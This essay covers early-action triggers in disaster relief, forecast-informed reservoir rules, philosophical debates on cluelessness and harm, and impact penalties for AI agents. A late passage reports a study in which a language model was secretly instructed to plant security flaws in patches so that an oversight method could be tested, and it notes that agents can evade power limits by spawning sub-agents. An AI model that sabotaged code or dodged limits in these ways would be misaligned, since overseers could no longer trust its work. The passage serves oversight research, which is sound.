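Red Cross and Red Crescent societies pay for some disaster preparations in advance and leave others until a forecast triggers them. Under an early action protocol, a national society agrees beforehand which forecast will trigger action, what its volunteers will do and where the money will come from. The societies' international federation, the IFRC, funds these plans. Its *Practical Information for National Societies on Forecast-based Financing* (2022) divides the budget into yearly readiness work such as training and drills, stocks of goods that keep for years, and early actions, which the federation pays for only when a forecast reaches the trigger. Readiness and stocks can take up to 65% of the budget, so a society may spend most of its money before any alarming forecast arrives.

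The brochure's examples show how the actions change with lead time:

| Hazard | Lead time | Early actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone, Bangladesh | 30 hours | Move people and livestock to shelters |
| Cyclone, Mozambique | 3 days | Hand out kits to reinforce houses and schools |
| Cold wave, Peru | 5 days | Hand out warm clothing and veterinary kits |
| Extreme winter, Mongolia | 6 weeks | Give herders cash and animal care kits |
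| Drought, Niger | Months | Supply drought-adapted seed, then restock grain banks |

When there is more notice, the actions tend to be useful even if the forecast is wrong. Plans with a lead time of more than three days should also include a stop mechanism, so that the society halts and returns unspent money if the risk falls.

*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) sets out the method behind such plans. Planners list possible actions, cross out any that crews couldn't finish in time, and then cross out any that would cost too much to take in vain, given the forecast's probability. In a British trial of extreme rainfall alerts, forecasters issued the lowest of three alerts when the chance of very heavy rain reached 10%. In the areas studied, flooding followed 9 of 36 such alerts. Emergency services said that if fewer than 70% of alerts proved correct,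 they could feasibly do no more than raise awareness.

People who know the probability of heavy rain still don't know how badly it will affect them, so many weather services issue impact-based warnings. The UK's Met Office places each warning on a grid, with the likelihood of the effects on one axis and their severity on the other, and the position determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely, or that severe damage is possible but unlikely. These call for different precautions, so an agent should report likelihood and severity separately, even if it also gives a colour.

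### Two triggers in Bangladesh

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a two-stage plan that the World Food Programme (WFP) used for floods on Bangladesh's Jamuna River in July 2020. Ten days ahead, when models showed a more than 50% chance of a flow that the river exceeds about once in five years, WFP began phoning people on existing aid lists to check their details. The callers didn't mention a flood, so a false alarm at this stage would have wasted little money and done little damage to trust. A week later, a five-day forecast predicted that the river would reach 85 cm above the official danger level, and WFP began sending money to 23,434 households. In 2019, similar payments had arrived 100 days after the flood peak.

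The households that got the money were more likely to move relatives and livestock to safety. Based on what households later recalled, those that got the money were also 62% less likely to go a whole day without food during the flood. The study compared them with households on the same lists that didn't have a working account with the one payment company WFP used. Because the study wasn't randomised, the two groups could have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see.

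A randomised trial found smaller benefits, though it addressed a different question. In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same payment either within days of a flood's peak or at least a month after it. Before the later payments arrived, households in the early group scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported better mental health. Once everyone had been paid, the groups were about the same. In Nepal, even the early payments came after the peak, so the trial there tested fast relief more than prevention. The researchers studied only floods that happened, so their results don't include the cost of sending money to villages that stay dry.

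Humphrey and Kurtz reviewed these and other trials and concluded that early cash protects livelihoods best when the threat is severe, the payment is large and people have a clear period in which to act. In Somalia, a single payment of $210 before a drought reduced livestock losses, but three monthly payments of $70 did not reduce them significantly. In Niger, where drought coincided with insecurity and crop pests, early cash improved people's diets but protected livelihoods no better than later aid. An agent may foresee a harm that develops slowly from several causes and still have no obvious early action to take.

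### How often is it acceptable to act in vain?

Before setting any trigger for action, the Red Cross in north-eastern Uganda asked its disaster managers how often they would accept acting in vain. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) reports that they would accept it about half the time for handing out water purification supplies, digging drainage trenches, and moving food to high ground. They dropped evacuation from the plan because about a quarter of them wouldn't accept even one needless evacuation. The 50% figure is uncertain, since people often say 50% when they aren't sure.

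The researchers counted an action as successful if a flood came while the action was still useful, which was 30 days for the water supplies and 90 for the trenches. How long a precaution lasts matters a lot when the flood's timing is uncertain. If the agent knows that a flood will come within 30 days, with every day equally likely, a three-day evacuation starting today has a 10% chance of covering it, while a trench that lasts 90 days is certain to. Longer-lasting precautions can therefore make up for some of the skill that forecasts lose at longer lead times.

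The managers still couldn't be sure that the plan would meet their limit. The researchers had a record of 2,014 days of forecasts and river readings, and they resampled this record 10,000 times to see how much the results could vary. If the Red Cross acted whenever the forecast probability reached 30%, there was a 24% chance that it would act in vain more than half the time. Raising the trigger to 70% lowered that chance only to 18%, because the record contained so few floods.

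Such plans still have a short record. IFRC's *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers a simplified version of the protocol, which societies had activated five times by June 2025. The hazard arrived in Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Greece but not in Djibouti or Nepal. In two of the three countries where it arrived, work began much closer to the event than planned. Five cases are too few to establish how often activations are in vain, and the reviewers didn't measure whether the actions helped.

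Plans can also miss a disaster completely. When severe floods struck Pakistan in September 2025, the trigger in one badly hit province's simplified plan was never met. Much of the damage in that province came from cloudbursts outside the areas the plan covered.

### A reservoir that uses forecasts

Operators of Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, have to keep part of it empty in case of a flood. Under the old manual, they had to release water from that space "regardless of the upcoming weather", as an official of the US Army Corps of Engineers put it in FISHBIO's *This Northern California reservoir has pioneered a way to store more water*.

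Russian River Flood Control's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO)* describes a draft manual that lets operators keep some of this water if five-day river flow forecasts show that it is safe. They can store up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres) in the flood space, and the rest stays empty. The Army Corps first allowed this as a temporary exception in the 2019 water year. Sonoma Water's *Officials commemorate revised water control manual for Lake Mendocino* (2025) reports that officials signed the permanent change in October 2025. It was the first change to the flood rules in the dam's 66 years.

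In April 2026, after a fairly dry season, the lake held 84,000 acre-feet. A local water official estimated in The Ukiah Daily Journal's *Less rain, more storage* (2026) that it would have held less than 68,000 under the old rules. That gain is larger than the 11,650 limit, so part of it probably came from other changes to the schedule. The estimate comes from an agency that helped develop the method, and eight seasons are too few to show how the rules would perform in a once-a-century flood. Nearby Lake Sonoma still relies on a temporary exception, which has let operators store 8% more water, and Sonoma Water says further studies could lead to a new manual by 2030.

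Operators can reverse the risk of storing extra water if they can release that water before the storm. Releasing 14 million cubic metres in five days requires an average flow of about 33 cubic metres per second, which the river downstream has to carry safely. If the release took ten days, a skilful five-day forecast would come too late. An agent that relies on a forecast to take a reversible risk should therefore be able to undo its action within the period its forecasts reliably cover.

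### What an AI agent could do at each distance

These cases suggest a pattern for AI agents, but they come from disaster relief and dam management, where people made the decisions, so the pattern needs testing on agents before anyone relies on it. Here, a harm is "near" if the agent can forecast it well and "distant" if it can't. A thunderstorm six hours away can be distant, while a reservoir running dry in six weeks may be near.

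For near harms, the agent can often tell which act will hurt whom, so it should take specific precautions. The reservoir agent would delay a release or have the streets cleared. An agent about to delete a company's customer records would make a backup and check that it works.

Middle-distance harms are those for which the agent's forecasts are more accurate than the base rate but seldom justify an expensive response. For these harms, the agent should make cheap preparations that it can cancel, and warn the people who could do more. Four months before a possible shortage, the reservoir agent could reserve water from a neighbouring district, tell the authority how likely the shortage is, and set a date for deciding whether to buy. It should write down beforehand which forecasts would lead it to buy and which to cancel, because otherwise it could keep putting off the decision until the shortage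 arrives.

An agent can't predict distant harms well enough to choose a specific precaution against them. The agent and the people who run it should have a duty to notice such harms early and keep the means to reverse them. In the valley, the authority could record farm sales and school enrolment every year, and decide in advance how large a fall would require a review. It could also lease the farmers' water to the suburb for five years instead of selling it, and maintain the canal in the meantime. With the figures used earlier, keeping the canal usable for ten years would be worth up to $3.5 million.

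Review dates work best if permission ends unless somebody renews it. IFRC's *Simplified Early Action Protocol* (2022) gives each simplified plan two years, after which the national society must get it revalidated. An agent's authority to manage a river could expire in the same way. The expiry date needs some thought, though, because Pakistan's flood plan was due to lapse in July 2025, at the height of the monsoon, and the society had to request an extension to cover the rest of the season.

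### Trust, turnover and late discovery

Frequent warnings produce many false alarms, and people may stop listening. After forecasters linked the El Niño of 1998 to a likely drought in southern Africa, farmers planted less. The drought didn't come, and the public reacted angrily, partly because many people had mistaken a higher chance of drought for a definite prediction. The IFRC's principle of "no regret" assumes that communities benefit from early actions even if no disaster follows. That is sometimes true, but the Uganda researchers point out that an agency would have spent the money on something else if it had known no flood was coming.

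The agent can include lost trust in its calculation. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add an extra cost for acting in vain. If each false alarm costs a further $k$, the rule for acting changes from $p > C/L$ to

$$p > \frac{C + k}{L + k}$$

If needlessly clearing the streets also does $200,000 worth of damage to public trust, the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. Quiet preparations such as WFP's phone calls have a very small $k$, so the agent can make them much earlier than it warns the public. But nobody knows how to put a reliable dollar value on trust, and an authority wanting to avoid embarrassment could set $k$ high enough to justify never warning anyone.

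Monitoring for distant harms may also have to outlast the agent. Developers replace their models every year or so, and companies close. A duty to watch the valley for twenty years has to belong to an organisation that will still exist, such as the water authority, with money set aside at the start and records that a different system can read. Upgrades create work even when the operator stays the same. The flood model used in the Uganda study had already changed several times by the time the researchers published, and each change required recalculating the triggers.

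The hardest cases are harms that become visible only when it is too late to reverse them. Monitoring helps only if

$$\text{time to detect} + \text{time to respond} < \text{time until the harm is permanent}$$

If farmers give up after two dry years, the authority can survey them yearly, spend six months repairing canals, and still have six months to spare. But pumping too much groundwater can permanently compact the ground that holds it, and much of the damage may be done before a survey finds the land sinking. The authority has to guard against such harms before it acts, for example by trying the plan in one small area or capping how much the agent may pump. Some researchers try to build this caution into an AI's objective by penalising irreversible changes.

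The authority could reserve this caution for cases where someone can describe how the damage would happen and why monitoring would miss it, so that far-fetched harms don't block every plan. Engineers can explain both for compacted ground. The rule gives no protection against harms that nobody has thought of.

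## Is anyone answerable for effects that no one could have predicted?

Almost every act eventually causes some harm that no one has thought of and so no one can take precautions against. Philosophers have long argued about whether such effects bear on what a person ought to do, and much of the modern argument starts from a fact about human conception.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) traces what could follow if a man stops on his way home to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, he and the woman reach every point on their routes at slightly different times, so they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

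MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) estimate in *The Paralysis Argument* that an act has probably changed which child is conceived once it has disturbed about 700,000 days of people's lives. One short trip may not disturb that many, but even a drive to the supermarket has some chance of changing a conception, and each changed birth disturbs many more days. The time a reservoir's gates open could therefore help determine who is alive in 200 years.

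### Lenman's bandit and Moore's ripples

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this fact against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Shiller quotes his example in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. In 100 BC, a bandit in what is now southern Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Judged by its results, the bandit's mercy may have been a catastrophe, though nobody could have known it for two thousand years.

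MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* outline Lenman's argument that consequentialism is false. Many acts change who is later born, so their foreseeable results are a tiny part of their actual results. If an act is right only when its actual results are best, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly. They could also hardly tell whether Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust was wrong, since it too changed who was later born, but everyone can tell that it was wrong.

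G. E. Moore, himself a consequentialist, had seen the difficulty a century earlier. In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he wrote that to prove an act is our duty we would have to know its effects "throughout an infinite future", while our knowledge of causes covers only a short time. He tentatively suggested that an act's effects may eventually shrink to "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area", which we can disregard. J. J. C. Smart later compared these distant effects to the furthest ripples on a pond.

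Greaves thinks it is implausible that an act's unforeseen effects fade with time. If an act changes which child is born, that effect doesn't shrink, and the number of changed births grows from one generation to the next. The difference between what one child does over a lifetime and what another would have done almost certainly matters more than whether one woman got help crossing the road.

### Cancelling on average

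If the distant effects don't fade, the good ones almost never cancel the bad ones. Suppose an act has 10,000 distant effects, each equally likely to save a life or end one, independently of the others. The average total is zero, but the typical total is about √10,000, or a net 100 lives saved or lost. With a million effects, it is about 1,000 lives. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that a given act will turn out better overall than the alternative.

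A person choosing between two acts doesn't need that confidence, though. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her does. If the chances are equal, the distant effects contribute

$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times 100 = 0$$

to the comparison, and the benefit to the woman settles it. The stakes far away may be much larger than her safety, but they give no reason to value her safety less.

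Lenman objects that this treats ignorance as knowledge of equal odds. The principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no evidence favouring any of them, can contradict itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf you have never seen. The chance that the book is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are ten colours including red.

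Greaves accepts that the principle fails as a general rule but argues that some restricted version must be correct. People rightly give a coin they know nothing about a 50% chance of landing heads, and medical statisticians rely on similar reasoning when they interpret trials. Her reply works for ripples like those in the dictator stories, which resemble the coin more than the book because swapping the two acts leaves the evidence unchanged.

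Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) adds the statistical reply that certain patterns of action tend to have better results even if single acts are unpredictable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each act does 1 unit of foreseeable good and has random distant effects with a typical size of 1,000 units. One act has a 50.04% chance of turning out well overall. A million independent acts do a million units of foreseeable good, while their random effects add up to a typical total of 1,000 × √1,000,000, which is also a million. The whole pattern then has about an 84% chance of turning out well, and with 100 million acts a good overall result is practically certain.

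This would be reassuring for a developer whose agent makes the same choice millions of times, but the arithmetic holds only if the distant effects are independent. That is doubtful, since all the acts affect the same future. An agent that changes a million births in one region produces one different population there, not a million independent outcomes. The cancelling argument is a sounder basis for ignoring distant effects because it assumes only equal odds.

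### When the reasons don't mirror each other

Greaves calls the old woman's case simple cluelessness. She thinks there is a harder kind, complex cluelessness, in which people have specific reasons to expect large distant effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators rank it highly based on good data about how many young children the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, directly and through parents' later decisions about how many children to have. Some people argue that the world has too many people and others that it has too few, and the effect on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the children. Outside funding for health care might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide it. None of these arguments has an exact counterpart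 pointing the other way, so nothing justifies setting the odds of a good or bad overall effect at 50–50.

One way to represent such uncertainty is with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a plan will bring a distant gain of 10 or a loss of 10, and the evidence supports any probability of gain from 30% to 70%. The plan's expected value is then anywhere from −4 to +4, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Greaves considers three rules:

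- An act is permitted unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. Both the plan and doing nothing are permitted.
- An act is permitted only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range. Neither is permitted.
- Where the probabilities disagree, there is no definite answer to whether an act is permitted.

Under the first rule, the choice is like a donkey's between two equally good bales of hay, and the donkey should simply pick one. Under the second, every option is wrong, which could also leave someone picking at random. Greaves tentatively prefers the third because it best explains why people find these choices so uncomfortable. But she also points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to give up caffeine has the same structure, and most people cope with those decisions, so the discomfort may not reveal anything deep.

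*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. The boundary is certainly blurred, since a drive to the supermarket randomly changes who is born in the future but also burns petrol, which has effects in a known direction. The distinction can still be applied to individual effects, even if it can't be applied to whole acts. The reservoir agent can ignore the chance that a release leads to the birth of a tyrant, but not the arguments about whether the valley's families would be better or worse off in the city. When nobody can weigh such arguments, the case for leases and review dates is stronger because they leave time to learn.

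### Do effects fade or last?

Shiller revives a version of Moore's idea that doesn't require births to stop changing. If a deck is shuffled fairly, starting with the three of diamonds on top doesn't affect the chance of drawing any particular card. If nature contains enough genuine chance, the generations between the bandit and Hitler may work like a shuffle. Sparing the woman made Hitler himself possible, but it may hardly have changed the chance that someone like him would come to power.

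On this view, an act can change who lives in the 22nd century without noticeably changing the odds of war or democracy. Weather and climate differ in a similar way, since the order of storms can't be predicted far ahead but their frequency can. The argument depends on chance being part of the laws of nature. If everything that happens is fixed in advance, no act's effects are a matter of chance, although the cancelling argument would still apply.

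Other philosophers have asked how long a difference lasts when someone tries to make one. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) tests longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on the far future. Its models assume that each year there is a constant chance $r$ that some outside event wipes out the difference. If the difference is worth $v$ a year for as long as it lasts, its total expected value is about

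$$\frac{v}{r}$$

If the annual rate $r$ is 1%, a lasting improvement is worth about 100 years of benefits, and if $r$ is 0.1%, it is worth about 1,000. This is roughly the steady state model, in which humanity stays on Earth. In the cubic growth model, people settle other star systems, so the value at stake grows with the cube of time. The total is then proportional to $1/r^4$, so halving $r$ multiplies it by 16 instead of 2.

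Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending it on vitamin A supplements, and assumes the first would lower the risk over the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. In the cubic model, reducing the risk still beats the supplements if $r$ is below about 0.000135 a year, meaning the difference made lasts more than about 7,400 years on average. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney generally chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. Even so, the case for longtermism looks robust for people willing to act on minuscule chances of astronomical benefits, but for everyone else it may depend on disputed facts about the future.

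David Thorstad has challenged one of those supposed facts, that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Reducing the risk of extinction now is enormously valuable only if later risks are much lower. Suppose instead that the risk is 20% in every century, and that each century humanity survives is worth $v$. The whole future is then worth $4v$. Halving the risk in this century alone raises that to $4.5v$, a gain of half a century's value, because the risk returns to 20% in the next century.

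These models concern people who have reason to think they are pushing the future in a particular direction, so they don't show that accidental effects are foreseeable. They do show that a standard shouldn't give a distant harm great weight merely because it would be permanent if nothing interfered. The weight should also depend on an estimate of how likely the harm is to last.

### The paralysis argument

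Equally likely distant harms and benefits cancel out only if they count equally, but most non-consequentialists think the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons to help. That is why it is wrong to run someone over on the way to rescuing five people from drowning. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this belief, combined with the facts about births, would require people to do as little as possible.

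Suppose that harms a person causes count double. An act with an even chance of a distant benefit of 10 or a distant harm of 10 is then worth

$$0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times (2 \times 10) = -5$$

A drive to the supermarket with a thousand such effects scores −5,000, and the benefit of the groceries can't offset that. If the driver stays at home, people will still die and be saved in later centuries, but she will only have allowed these effects. Neither the harms nor the benefits then get extra weight, so the score is 0 and she should stay at home. Saving a child's life scores lower than the drive, because everything the child and its descendants go on to do is an effect of the rescue.

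MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion that everyone should sit still as absurd, and they use it to show that something is wrong with the usual beliefs about harm. They illustrate those beliefs with a pair of enchanted dice that will either save a life or kill someone, with roughly even odds as far as the player knows. The player gets a dollar for rolling them. Most people who think harm is worse than a missed benefit would refuse to roll, and the drive to the supermarket looks like the same gamble on a larger scale.

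The argument applies especially to harm-avoidance standards because they give harms more weight than benefits. A rule that weighs the two equally adds no penalty for pure uncertainty, but a rule that counts harms double adds one for every unpredictable effect, and a longer time horizon brings in more of these effects. A harm-avoidance standard that required an agent to look further ahead would therefore make it less willing to act, even if it learned nothing by looking.

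The reservoir agent would avoid some of this problem because all its options affect people. Holding water back changes people's lives too, so each option carries a similar penalty and the penalties roughly cancel. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that keeping still can count as doing harm. For example, if an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you have killed her. But an agent that can refuse a job has an option closer to staying at home, and a rule of this kind would push it to refuse.

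Their preferred solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, where large expected benefits could outweigh the extra weight given to harms. If harms count double and are the same size as the benefits, distant effects would need more than a two-thirds chance of being good. Nobody could show that for an ordinary decision about a river, and a person who adopted this solution would have to devote practically every act to posterity.

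### Limiting the rule to harms someone could expect

Lenman's own view avoids the problem more easily. He thinks people "should ordinarily simply not regard" unforeseeable effects "as of moral concern". MacAskill and Mogensen reply that nobody can define "unforeseeable" without absurd results. Suppose an effect is unforeseeable if its probability is below some fixed limit, and pressing a button has a chance just under that limit of killing one person. Before pressing it, you learn that it would instead kill a million people, with the same probability. Clearly you should think again, but under this definition the deaths are still unforeseeable, so you could ignore them and press the button.

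Greaves's definition avoids this problem with a fixed cut-off. She counts an effect as foreseeable if we have overall reason to think it more likely on one course of action than on another, however small the chance. Pressing the button makes a million deaths more likely, so those deaths are foreseeable. A fatal crash in 2140 is unforeseeable because nobody has reason to think it more likely if the driver goes to the supermarket than if she stays at home.

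Another proposal would limit people's responsibility to harms that don't pass through someone else's free choice. MacAskill and Mogensen give the counterexample of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing what they are for, and who isn't excused by the dictator's choice to use them. They also imagine a stage magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms, with a button that will cause an audience member's death. Anyone who presses it has killed that person, however complex the chain of causes.

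Both cases are convincing, but in both the person knows what will happen. They show only that a long or indirect chain doesn't excuse a harm that someone has reason to expect, which leaves open whether a harm counts when nobody has any reason to expect it from one act more than from another. A comment on the forum post *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* points out that we might blame an arms trader but wouldn't consider blaming every supply chain that made a murder possible.

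A driver might also say that her trip was fair to everyone because it made nobody's prospects worse. MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to a town that buys a self-driving ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever that would save more patients. Everyone in the town may be safer on average, yet most people would still object. Greaves's definition can explain the difference, because buying the ambulance makes a particular kind of death more likely, that of pedestrians it runs over, whereas the drive doesn't make any kind of distant death more likely. The town therefore has to justify the pedestrians' deaths.

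Under this solution, the driver should disregard the deaths she will probably cause in the end, because about as many would have followed if she had stayed at home. Someone who believes that saving one stranger never justifies killing another could call that cheating. For effects that nobody can ever trace, the solution does weaken the distinction between causing harm and allowing it, but this seems better than a rule against rescuing children.

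Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives a further reason to doubt that individual distant harms can be attributed to an act. Suppose you helped an old woman instead of going to the pub. Hájek argues that there is no true answer to which ticket would have won the next lottery if you had gone to the pub, because the draw could have gone many ways. The same goes for which children people would have conceived. So it is rarely true that someone who dies centuries later would have lived if you had acted differently.

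Chances still matter on this view. If a psychopath connects a doomsday device to a coin toss, what he does is obviously wrong, even though it isn't true that billions of people would die, since the coin might land the other way. Some accounts of harm also don't depend on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh (2020) defends a broader view that includes one such account, which compares a person's condition at different times. Unruh argues that the idea of harm can still guide decisions with long-term effects.

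### Blame, wrongness and repair

A standard limited to foreseeable harms will still leave some people hurt. Suppose the agent releases water carefully, but the rising water starts a landslide along a fault that no geologist had reason to look for, and the landslide destroys a house.

Moore defined duty by actual results, so he would say that the release may have been contrary to duty, but he separated this from blame. He wrote that we don't blame people severely for failing to do something they couldn't have been expected to think of, though we still think it a pity that they didn't do it. If an act is instead judged by the results a person had reason to expect, the release wasn't even wrong. On either view, blame requires more than a bad result, and many philosophers think it requires ill will or too little concern for other people.

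The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel differently from any bystander and may want to make amends, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. A similar point applies to an organisation, whether or not it has feelings. The water authority chose to run the river, and the public it serves benefits from that, so it is fairer for that public to share the cost of the lost house than for one unlucky family to bear it.

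The authority also owes the family an explanation, because it has records they don't have. It should tell them what the agent forecast, who approved the plan and why nobody had surveyed the slope. An honest explanation will make the next landslide of this kind foreseeable.

People can repair harm they didn't foresee, but only if someone later traces it to its cause. The authority can trace a landslide to a release within days. But nobody will trace a car crash in 2140 to the minute the gates opened, so the authority can't identify anyone to compensate or any harm to explain.

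Ignorance isn't always an excuse. In her 1983 paper *Culpable Ignorance*, the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. The doctor doesn't know about the danger, but only because he hasn't kept up with his medical journals. If he is to blame, it is because of that earlier failure. In the reservoir case, the people who decide what the agent checks make the earlier choice, so they may be at fault for a harm that neither they nor the agent foresaw.

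Philosophers disagree about how much the doctor must have known when he neglected his reading. Some say he is to blame only if he realised at the time that it could lead to harm. Others say he is to blame if a reasonable person would have realised this. The first test is a poor basis for a harm-avoidance standard because it excuses people who never think about risk.

As in negligence cases, it is more useful to ask whether a reasonable inquiry at the time would have changed the forecast. If villagers reported cracks in the hillside and the authority ignored them, ignorance doesn't excuse it for the landslide. No inquiry could have revealed which children would be born because of the release, so the authority isn't to blame for not knowing that. The valley's decline falls between these cases. In the first year, no study could have predicted whether the farmers would leave, but a yearly count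 of farm sales would have shown them starting to go. If the authority never counted, it is to blame for still not knowing by the tenth year.

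## How can limited foresight be built into an AI agent's objective?

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to earn more reward. The reward covers only what its designers thought to include. If they reward the reservoir agent only for meeting the demand for water, its training doesn't teach it to protect the farmers. Nobody can list every harm in advance, so some researchers have tried penalising agents for changing the world more than their task requires.

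### Penalising impact

A penalty of this kind is called an impact measure. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) explains that it needs a baseline to compare the agent's effects with, a measure of how much has changed, and a world model, which is the agent's internal picture of how the world works.

Each obvious baseline has a problem. If the baseline is the world when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause, such as a village growing upstream. If the baseline is the world had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its past effects, even after people have come to depend on them. Several researchers therefore compare each act with doing nothing at that moment, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) does. But a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash, and a reservoir agent that does nothing may let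 the lake overflow. For the reservoir, a better baseline might be what human operators would have done. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a similar reference point, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human.

The measure of change has to ignore trivial differences, since every act rearranges atoms. The physical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, because slightly shifting the planets' orbits over a billion years would move far more mass than killing everyone on Earth.

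The agent's world model matters because small actions can have large, unpredictable effects. Naiff and Goel point out that even lifting a finger can eventually change who is born. If developers penalised an agent for every difference it made, the penalty would be enormous whatever it did. Naiff and Goel therefore conclude that an impact measure should count only predictable impact.

Much of the later work builds on two measures from 2018–2020. Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the agent some extra goals and penalises acts that change how well it could achieve them. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the penalty is

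$$\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose that after doing nothing, the reservoir agent could score 10 at storing water, 5 at supplying farms and 5 at generating electricity. If a release changed these scores to 8, 4 and 6, the penalty would be (2 + 1 + 1)/20 = 0.2. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gathering power.

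Relative reachability, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, counts only losses. Let $R(x;y)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller the more steps it needs, and 0 if it can't get there at all. If the act leads to state $s'$ and the baseline is $s^b$, the penalty is the average loss over all $n$ possible states:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_y \max\big(R(s^b;y) - R(s';y),\, 0\big)$$

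If the agent let the farmers' canal collapse, it could no longer reach any state with a working canal, so the penalty would be large. Like a concern for option value, the penalty protects the chance to choose again later.

Both measures have mostly been used in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of squares. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) attributes this to the measures requiring an agent to observe the state of the world, which it can't fully do in an open-ended setting. An agent can also get around a limit on its power by creating a second agent that the limit doesn't cover.

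Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility to language-model agents. They replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an act and their scores for a safe default. The weight $\lambda$ on this penalty changes after every act:

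$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\text{loss} - \alpha)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment, the loss is 1 if the act caused harm and 0 if it didn't, and $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept. If $\alpha$ is 5%, one harmful act raises the weight as much as 19 harmless acts lower it, so the rate of harm settles near 5%.

One test of this method used 300 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Without oversight, 55% of the chosen patches had a planted flaw and 29% fixed the bug. With a 5% target, 5.0% had a flaw but only 14.3% fixed the bug, barely more than the 12% from always choosing the least thorough patch. In a text adventure game, the method cut ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward.

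Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It also depends on seeing the harm reasonably soon. If each harm comes to light up to $D$ steps late, their guarantee on the average rate after $t$ steps loosens by $D/(t+1)$. For an agent that acts once a day and causes harms that take twenty years to appear, $D$ is 7,300, and this extra term would take about 2,000 years to fall to 1%.

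### Comparing futures with and without the act

An agent could count only predictable impact by using its world model to compare an ensemble of futures in which it acts with one in which it doesn't, as event attribution does. Naiff and Goel describe an early version by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in which an act has low impact if future events are about equally likely with and without it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines a side effect as a change in the probabilities for designated parts of the world, such as financial ledgers, that the agent can't quickly reverse by itself.

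An invented weather system illustrates the comparison. Each day's rain is a number between 0 and 1. The next day's rain is twice that number, minus any whole part, so 0.3 leads to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Small errors in the starting number double every day. The town floods when the number is above 0.9, which in the long run happens on about 10% of days.

Suppose the agent is considering clearing a wood above the town, which would stir the air and add 0.0001 to today's number. If today's number is 0.3001, the number in 15 days will be 0.68 if the wood stays and 0.95, which means a flood, if the agent clears it. If today's number is 0.3002, the town floods only if the wood stays. The agent can't tell which is true, because its instruments show only that the number is between 0.300 and 0.301. It therefore simulates futures with starting values from across that range.

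Clearing the wood might also have a lasting effect. If bare ground absorbs less rain, the town floods whenever the number is above 0.8. These are the shares of futures with a flood:

| Days ahead | Wood stays | Clearing only stirs the air | Clearing also leaves bare ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 39% | 39% | 68% |
| 15 | 10% | 10% | 20% |

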